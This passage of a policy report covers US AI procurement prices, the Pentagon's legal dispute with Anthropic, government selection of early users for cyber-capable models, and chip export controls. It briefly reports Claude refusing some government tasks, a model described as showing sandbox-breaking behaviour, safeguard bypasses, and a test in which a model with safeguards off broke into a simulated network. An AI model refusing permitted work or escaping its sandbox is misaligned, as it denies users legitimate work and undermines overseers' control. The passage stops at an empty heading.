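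OneGov saves some effort that the formula leaves out. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, argues in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that one negotiation for the whole government is better than 50 separate ones. Smeltzer says some agencies have also used the OneGov prices to bargain for their own contracts. Both benefits would remain even if the AI prices rose to commercial levels.

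### Why developers sell below cost

One dollar doesn't cover the cost of serving a large agency. An hour of coding with Claude costs about 71 cents at list prices, so $1 would buy one official less than an hour and a half. The list price includes a margin, but no plausible margin is large enough for $1 to cover a year's use by thousands of people.

The usual explanation is that the cheap product is a loss leader, sold at a loss to bring in customers for other sales. A commentator in Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) compares the deals to discounts from his family restaurant's suppliers, who lost money on one item and made it back on others. Anthropic's stated reason, in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, was to remove cost barriers so that officials could use the same AI as private companies. Both explanations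 can be true, because a loss leader works by removing a cost barrier. The later move to metered billing fits the commercial explanation well.

Such an offer pays off when use grows. Anthropic says use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, and that about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use it. If all 3.5 million federal employees with access to OneGov tools used Claude as heavily as in the earlier illustration, the discounted bill would be about $302 million a year. Even a modest chance of that revenue could justify giving away a lot of computing in the first year. The developer also loses much less in that year if most of the 3.5 million rarely log in.

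Rivalry is another reason for the low prices. Once OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for $1, a competitor that charged a commercial price risked losing officials before they had tried its product. Entering early also helps a developer with slow security approvals. Claude for Government now has FedRAMP High authorisation, the federal clearance for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data, and a developer can spread the cost of approval over many agencies.

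US procurement rules allow most of this. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, has long defined "buying-in" as offering a price below expected cost and planning to recover the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. It warns that the practice can reduce competition but doesn't ban low offers. GAO, which also hears complaints from losing bidders, has repeatedly held that an agency may accept a fixed price below cost if the supplier can do the work.

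The regulation's main safeguard is of limited use for AI models. It tells contracting officers to stop suppliers from recovering their losses through follow-on contracts that are subject to cost analysis, a review of the supplier's own costs. Agencies seldom review costs for commercial products with a public price list, such as tokens. A discount from the list price looks like a bargain even if the seller is recovering earlier losses.

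The regulation also recommends getting a price commitment for as much of the whole purchase as practical. The first AI offers fell far short of that. As of September 2026, the month their offers were due to end, Google and Anthropic had announced no terms for the next year. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, the law requires prices on GSA's standing contracts, through which agencies order these tools, to result in the "lowest overall cost alternative". Whether a $1 offer meets that standard depends on how many years are compared. If one developer charges $1 for the first year and $864,000 for each of the next two, while a rival charges $500,000 every year, the first is nearly $500,000 cheaper after one year but about $228,000 more expensive after three.

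### Terms of use and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer also needs to know what it may do with a model. The Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The talks broke down over those two restrictions.

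In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. The government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, many times the value of the contract.

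Hegseth used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that openly enforcing a contract's usage limits didn't qualify (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). She also called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the government may not use unrelated powers to punish a supplier for its terms, but the Pentagon may still reject those terms and stop buying Claude, which Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, considers central to the ruling.

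The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive doesn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

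The Pentagon's practical worry is reasonable, because an army can't plan around a tool without knowing which orders the tool will carry out, and Claude had refused some tasks from government users. But the evidence for a continuing danger is weaker than the ruling suggests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates.

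The ruling's reach depends on how broadly later courts read the word "manipulate". Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading nearly all of them do what Anthropic did. The law sets other conditions, including that exclusion be necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought these conditions too weak. In her view, the ruling lets the Pentagon make any contractor choose between accepting its demands and being treated as a national security threat, although Congress meant the law for dangers such as foreign sabotage.

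On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Civilian agencies can still buy it at 40% off, so a contractor that serves both may need to run two sets of tools.

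An "any lawful use" clause doesn't guarantee a buyer unrestricted use, either. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, examines one such contract, between OpenAI and the Pentagon. OpenAI runs the model only on cloud servers and keeps control of its safety systems, which Tillipman argues could constrain the Pentagon more than the written limits Anthropic wanted. She considers the government's failure to secure enough transparency and audit rights a more serious problem than the dispute itself. An agency paying $1 had little bargaining power to demand these rights, because the developer could have withdrawn the offer, but an agency paying $864,000 a year has more.

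### States, pupils and citizens

Other governments can negotiate their own deals. In July 2026 California arranged for its state departments to buy Claude at a 50% discount, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The percentage is larger than the 40% GSA announced in October, but states can also buy on GSA's terms, so they can choose the better deal.

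Estonia's AI Leap, a programme to widen public access that the state and private companies started in 2025, aims to bring AI tools to upper-secondary pupils. A school programme has a known number of users, so a flat fee per pupil is easy to budget for. At the $15 a month that OpenAI normally charges for a government licence, licences for 20,000 pupils would cost $3 million for a ten-month school year. Metered billing would be cheaper if pupils used the model lightly, but a school would have to cap their use or accept an open-ended bill.

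A deal for all citizens would be harder to get at a nominal price because some of them already pay. Suppose a country has 1 million adults and 5% of them subscribe to a chatbot at $20 a month. The developer earns $1 million a month from them and would lose most of it if the state gave everyone the same product. It would want about $1 per adult a month to replace that revenue, plus the cost of serving the other 950,000. Developers had few existing contracts with federal agencies to lose, which helps explain why officials could get a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency.

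## How the US government came to choose who may use the most capable models

An agency that buys Claude or ChatGPT for its staff usually gets a model that anyone can buy. The strongest models often go to a small group of users first, and until June 2026 American developers chose that group themselves. The US government then began to take part in choosing, starting with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which was already on general sale.

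### When developers chose alone

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic kept it off general sale. The company gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing to let them repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools.

The reported results are large but hard to assess. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some participants found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants have fixed. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works mainly for the US government, reported that one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories in total, in 12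 days. The firm says a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

Anthropic's choice of users also left gaps, and excluded organisations could complain only to Anthropic, a private company that was free to ignore them. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India.

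OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, for users who need cyber capabilities that the public versions of its models withhold.

The government's role was to test models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements covered testing, and the companies still chose their customers.

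### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for releasing models with advanced cyber capabilities.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be to qualify. The tests behind that decision are classified, although officials may share their assessments with developers. The order doesn't define the term any further, so a developer has to ask the government whether its next model will be covered.

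A developer that takes part lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. The order sets no limit on the next stage, when the trusted partners have the model and the public doesn't, so the 30-day limit doesn't cap how long the government can hold up a public launch.

Developers then "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". This is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order doesn't specify how an organisation applies, what makes it trustworthy, or who makes the final decision if the developer and the government disagree.

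Another clause covers organisations that would struggle to get on such a list by themselves. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". There is no new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the government would fund expanded tools for states and localities.

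The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. Early access is of limited use without such coordination, because dozens of partners running the same model on the same popular software will find many of the same flaws, and the software's maker needs one clear report of each.

Two further clauses limit the order's legal force. Under one, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the other, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer can therefore cite the order in declining to take part, but an organisation left off the list can't use it to challenge its exclusion.

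According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order rejects the idea of a regulator that approves AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but it also creates what such a regulator would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, a week after the order. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations.

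On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to both, citing national security. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, which is presumably how the order could cover foreign users in California as well as customers abroad. To comply, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes this as a partial reversal of the June 12 order. An unnamed source quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) said the approved users included many Fortune 500 companies.

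Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* summarises the conditions in his letter: Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, and Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. The commitment to coordinate on future models probably matters most in the long run, because it gives the government a say in releases that the June 12 order did not mention.

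The government worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other models could already do what Fable 5 could do with its safeguards bypassed, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed this reply in an open letter.

Later evidence partly supports that reply. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic said an unnamed security firm had found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos detected were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Each of the other bugs must therefore have been caught by at least one rival. The figure is for a newer model than Fable 5 and comes from the seller, but it suggests that competitors can find most of what such a model can. The remaining sixth could still be enough for an attacker, who needs only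 one exploitable bug.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. The article objects to the method, calling the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" in which the government acts after release and without a stated rule. A review before June 9 would have kept customers from building on a model that became unavailable three days later.

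### GPT-5.6 and the partner list

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with what it called a limited preview. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the preview a few hours before the news about Mythos 5.

It was never clear who had chosen the first users of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said publicly that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that it chose them and then informed officials. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. If so, officials could reject individual customers.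 A company without access couldn't know whether to complain to OpenAI or to the government.

Officials were selecting trusted partners without finished rules, five weeks before the framework was due on August 1. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on the day of the preview by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

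On July 8, 12 days after the limited preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had gone along with the request as the quickest route to wider access, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

### The unpublished framework

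A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was complete and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

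The best-documented detail was leaked by three people familiar with the policy, who said that it wouldn't apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A practical argument for the exemption is that nobody can choose a model's users once its developer has published the weights. But the government could still ask the developer to give defenders the weights a month before everyone else, and under the reported exemption it would give up that option. The exemption makes sense only while open models remain clearly weaker than the best closed ones.

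By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework's publication. The White House still hadn't released it by October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

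### The position in December 2026

For the newest models, developers again appear to be making most of the decisions about who gets access. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Organisations apply for Mythos through Anthropic's own Cyber Verification Program or a separate one for the life sciences, and their tier in the cyber programme determines which security work they may do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions no government approval of its customers. OpenAI itself vets anyone who wants the model's cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

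| Model | Limited access began | Who chose the users | Who got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic | Glasswing members |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Anthropic | Glasswing members |
| Mythos 5, after the export order | June 26 | Anthropic, with government approval | Over 100 US organisations |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | OpenAI and the government, in unclear proportions | A small group of partners |
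| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Anthropic | Organisations that pass its verification |

Anthropic also lets customers of its enterprise service use Mythos 5.2 without being verified if they use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. Knowing who the users are matters less because the product restricts what they can do with the model.

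Foreign users have access again too. Data Ingenious, an Indian email company, announced on November 21 that it had access to Mythos 5.2, even though Lutnick's letter had limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Either that condition has lapsed or it never covered later versions. Without the text of the framework, a foreign company can't know whether its access depends on Anthropic alone.

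American public bodies now have a clearer route to access. On November 30, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A county hospital might qualify, but a private rural hospital would have to apply like any other company.

The administration has meanwhile turned to how developers oversee safety internally. On December 3 it met with six companies that had signed its voluntary September accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments concerns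 which customers get a model first.

### Who gets on the list

The trusted-partner list is a much less formal way to ration access than the methods public computing centres use. Singapore publishes quotas and selection criteria for its chips, and the American research resource has at least two reviewers read every proposal. The executive order doesn't provide for applications or reviewers. If Altman described the process accurately, officials approved or rejected customers that OpenAI had proposed, so an organisation needed a relationship with OpenAI before the government would consider it. That favours large companies, which tend to be developers' customers already.

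The order's stated purpose, to protect critical infrastructure, is the closest thing to a public criterion. It could justify favouring organisations that are easy to attack, such as the rural hospitals and utilities that the order names. It could also justify a quite different list, of companies whose software many people use, because each repair protects all of those users. Mozilla, for example, says that successive Claude models have left fewer and subtler bugs to find in its Firefox browser.

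Many Fortune 500 companies could qualify on the second ground because they operate payment networks or make widely used software. Others would mostly be protecting themselves. The government hasn't published the names, so outsiders can't tell which kind is more common.

The order also gives a rejected organisation no right of appeal. Export law, which gave the government its power over Mythos 5, offers little recourse either, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review. A court might still hear a claim that the government had violated the constitution, for example by punishing an organisation for its speech.

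### What a place is worth

The price of the restricted model doesn't reflect the value of being allowed to use it. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). An organisation that fails verification can't get access by offering to pay more.

Suppose a bank's systems contain flaws that a new model could find, and the bank needs 60 days to find and fix them. Once criminals have a model of similar strength, each day the flaws remain carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack that costs $20 million, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a day. If the bank and the criminals get the model on the same day, the bank's expected loss over the 60 days is $600,000. A 30-day head start halves that loss, so it is worth $300,000 to the bank. Scanning the bank's code might take 500 million input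 tokens and 50 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 at the Mythos price, so the bank would pay far more than the list price for early access.

The government could in principle auction the places and use the money to pay for access for poorer organisations. But bidders would consider only their own losses from an attack. If the bank's customers bear half of the $20 million loss and the bank doesn't have to compensate them, it will bid $150,000 for a place worth twice that to society. A rural hospital would bid even less, although its patients have a lot to lose. This is a good reason to allocate places by rule instead of by price, provided that the rule accounts for harm to outsiders.

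Being on the list also has commercial value. The day after Data Ingenious announced its access, its chief executive wrote that Mythos 5.2 security was "now delivered to our customers". The company didn't say in its statement what it had run on the model so far. With a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6, the first users can build products and automate work before their competitors, which has nothing to do with defending critical infrastructure. The 12-day preview gave them little time for this, but a preview of several months would favour them considerably.

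In security work, listed organisations' advantage over others depends on how much better the restricted model is. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards turned off, a difference of about 150 flaws. Ordinary customers get Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so they probably face a wider gap, which may be due more to the safeguards than to the model's ability.

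### The case for government selection

Defenders of selection argue first that the models have become dangerous, and the evidence for that is strong. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether the models could break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. With its cyber safeguards turned off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The average attempt cost about $168 in tokens, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50, UNIAN reports. The network was simpler than a real company's, and no security staff were watching it, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it was probably better protected than many real companies' networks.

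Each attempt costs $168 in tokens, which will deter almost no criminals. The main barriers are therefore safeguards and the vetting of users, and a head start gives defenders time to repair their systems in case those barriers fail. Booz Allen's example suggests that even the 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 was long enough for one analyst to look for flaws in eight systems, though probably too short to fix everything the analyst might find. Anthropic expects that checking flaws will become the bottleneck as models find more of them, and advises managers to set aside more staff for checking and repairs. A longer preview would help only partners with enough staff to do this work.

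Developers can give defenders a head start without the government, as Glasswing showed. But officials know things that companies don't, such as which systems foreign states are targeting and which utility failures would cause the most damage. They also have no interest in rewarding a developer's best customers. These advantages depend on officials choosing partners on those grounds, and secrecy makes that impossible to check.

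The government also has its own interest in using these models. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA, which sets the threshold for covered models, also spies on foreign computer networks, so it has reasons to want a powerful model early that are unrelated to protecting organizations such as community banks.

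### The case against it

Critics dispute whether the process is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after watching the government shut down a rival's model, Fable 5, two weeks earlier. Officially, under the order, developers decide whether to take part. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI was legally free to refuse but had seen from Fable 5 what might happen if it refused. The criticism isn't simply partisan, since the more right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation also calls the system involuntary licensing.

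The legal basis is weak if the system is in fact compulsory. Just Security, a law and policy website, says the order cites no statute that would support mandatory licensing, and expects the courts to stop any attempt to impose it without one. The government avoided that problem in the Fable 5 shutdown by relying on export law. No court appears to have decided whether the government can use export law to withdraw a chatbot from general sale. A developer would have to risk a long dispute with the government to find out, and the restrictions on Fable 5 ended in less than three weeks, too soon for a lawsuit to have got far.

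Secrecy makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and keeping it from the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the partners' names and the criteria are secret, so the public might never find out if it did.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors large developers, which have read the framework and can design their models and launch plans around it. Developers of open models were largely left out of the preview, but if open models are exempt, the secrecy harms them less than it seems to. Smaller companies with closed models would be the most clearly disadvantaged, because they might fall under rules they have never seen.

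RANE, a risk consultancy, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A 12-day delay is unlikely to do that. Unpredictability is more harmful, because a business choosing a model to build on can't rule out another case like Fable 5. Axios makes a similar complaint in *AI+ Government*, describing a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

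### Other countries

No other government appears to help choose the first users of individual models in this way. Britain's AISI comes closest in its technical work, testing frontier models, sometimes before release and with their safeguards off. But it is a research organisation inside a government department, and it lets developers choose their customers. British companies' access to Mythos therefore depends on Anthropic and, at times, on the US government.

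Since 2023, China has required many companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The state therefore decides which models go on sale, but ordinary customers can generally use a service once it is approved. The US government, by contrast, has had no formal approval process for models but has at times had a say in which customers could use them.

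### Proposals for reform

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law that gives the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, so it would keep the power but limit how a president can use it. But its proposals focus on developers and the public, and would do less to help an organisation the government had left off a list of partners.

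Publishing the framework, as the left-right coalition demands, would help such organisations more. The risk that attackers could learn from what is published is a fair reason to keep the NSA's tests classified, but not to withhold the rules on how to apply, how long a limited release may last, or who hears a complaint. The government could name every partner once the model was on general sale, since doing so earlier might point attackers towards organisations that are still repairing their systems.

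The administration's own plans are less definite. On October 4 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton says people want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force is considering whether to make developers report security incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's findings will also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and possible harm from excessive regulation.

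One option is to let the industry oversee itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may permit developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. A similar body for AI could publish rules and follow regular procedures without waiting for Congress. If the largest developers ran it, though, they would write the rules for their smaller competitors, an advantage that Stan's article already attributes to them.

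Congress may also take up the matter. Democratic representatives have questioned whether the task force will produce enforceable protections, and their party won new majorities in November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Democrats will probably investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. The task force's recommendations are due around February 1, 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

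## Chips sold abroad: licences, fees and state credit

The US government began restricting foreign sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, nearly four years before it had a say in who could use Mythos 5. It has since tried national quotas, charged for access to the Chinese market and let allies buy chips in exchange for promises. It also helps American companies find foreign buyers.

### How an export licence allocates chips

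A company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each type of application. It refuses nearly all applications that fall under a presumption of denial, but applicants who meet the conditions for case-by-case review have a real chance of approval. The rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Nvidia may need a US licence to ship a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia.

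When licences are scarce, a licence to buy is valuable. Suppose a chip sells for $25,000 and a company without a licence would pay $32,000 for the chip. A licence to buy it at the normal price is then worth $7,000 to that company. The buyer keeps the $7,000 if the price stays the same, but the seller can take some of it by charging licensed buyers more, and the government can take some by charging for the licence.

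BIS can also restrict a single company, without issuing a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement on certain products. According to Mondaq (2026), Nvidia received such letters about China as recently as 2025, and the June 2026 order on Fable 5 was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

### Quotas by country

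The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips largely without limit. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained effectively barred from buying them. Most other countries, including India, Portugal and the United Arab Emirates, were each capped at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, over three years. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the cap equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards it, and companies that met security standards could apply for larger allocations.

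Running continuously, 50,000 H100s could have trained Llama 3.1 405B in 26 days, so the cap would have let a middle-tier country train a strong model by 2024 standards, but not host the largest chip clusters. The cap was also the same regardless of population, so India would have been allowed one chip for every 29,000 people and Portugal one for every 210.

The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS didn't formally rescind most of it until November 19, 2026. For those 18 months exporters had to work around a rule that had not been formally withdrawn, and the law firm says it was unclear which parts remained valid.

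### Paying for permission to sell to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to stay just within earlier export limits. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, a reversal that drew rare public criticism from fellow Republicans, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration to Supercharge AI Sales to Allies, Loosen Environmental Rules* (2025). In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, its main American rival, accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

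The legal basis for that arrangement was doubtful. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The companies had offered the money to get licences, which would weaken any argument by the administration that they had volunteered it. Late that August, Nvidia said the government had still not published any regulation putting the 15% into effect. Few H20s were sold on these terms, because the Chinese authorities discouraged local companies from buying them.

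On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China for a 25% fee (JD Supra, 2026). This time the government collected the money as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows.

The tariff works because export rules require the chips to pass through the United States. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of the H200 and similar chips from the United States to China case by case, but it kept a presumption of denial for exports from anywhere else, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. Nvidia therefore has to import them from Taiwan, which triggers a 25% tariff on advanced chips not meant for American use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors*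 lists use in US data centres among the exemptions. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but EY (2026) notes that the government does not allow this for the chip tariff.

The tariff is legally safer than a share of revenue, but it could still be challenged. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. These chips are imported only to be re-exported, so a court might well decide that the tariff is really a tax on exports. The companies that pay it have the clearest right to sue, but they have little reason to challenge an arrangement that opens a market to them.

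Under the other conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarises, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and they can't reduce the production capacity available to Americans. Chinese buyers must also have their own compliance procedures, including checks on their customers. BIS has few ways to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre, so this last condition depends heavily on the buyers.

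### What the charge adds to a chip

Nvidia doesn't publish an H200 price, so the table assumes $25,000. It also assumes that the importer pays the tariff on the price Nvidia receives.

| Charge | Who bears it | Buyer pays | Nvidia keeps | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of revenue | Nvidia | $25,000 | $21,250 | $3,750 |
| 15% of revenue | Buyer | $29,412 | $25,000 | $4,412 |
| 25% tariff | Nvidia | $25,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
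| 25% tariff | Buyer | $31,250 | $25,000 | $6,250 |

The increase from the 15% revenue share to the 25% tariff is smaller than it looks. The revenue share was a percentage of everything the buyer paid, but the tariff applies to the value before duty, so it takes 20% of the final price.

Whether Nvidia or its Chinese customer bears the tariff depends on the alternatives each has. Nvidia has little reason to accept less from a Chinese customer when others will pay the full price, and H200 rents rose sharply in 2026. In such a market, the buyer probably bears most of the tariff. If the buyer could get a good enough Chinese chip instead, Nvidia would have to absorb more of the tariff or lose the sale.

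Even if the buyer bears all of it, the $6,250 charge is a weak deterrent. Spread over four years of continuous use, it adds about 18 cents an hour, compared with a market rent of $3.10 an hour for the older H100. That is unlikely to stop a company that needs the chips to train a leading model from buying them.

### How many chips reached China

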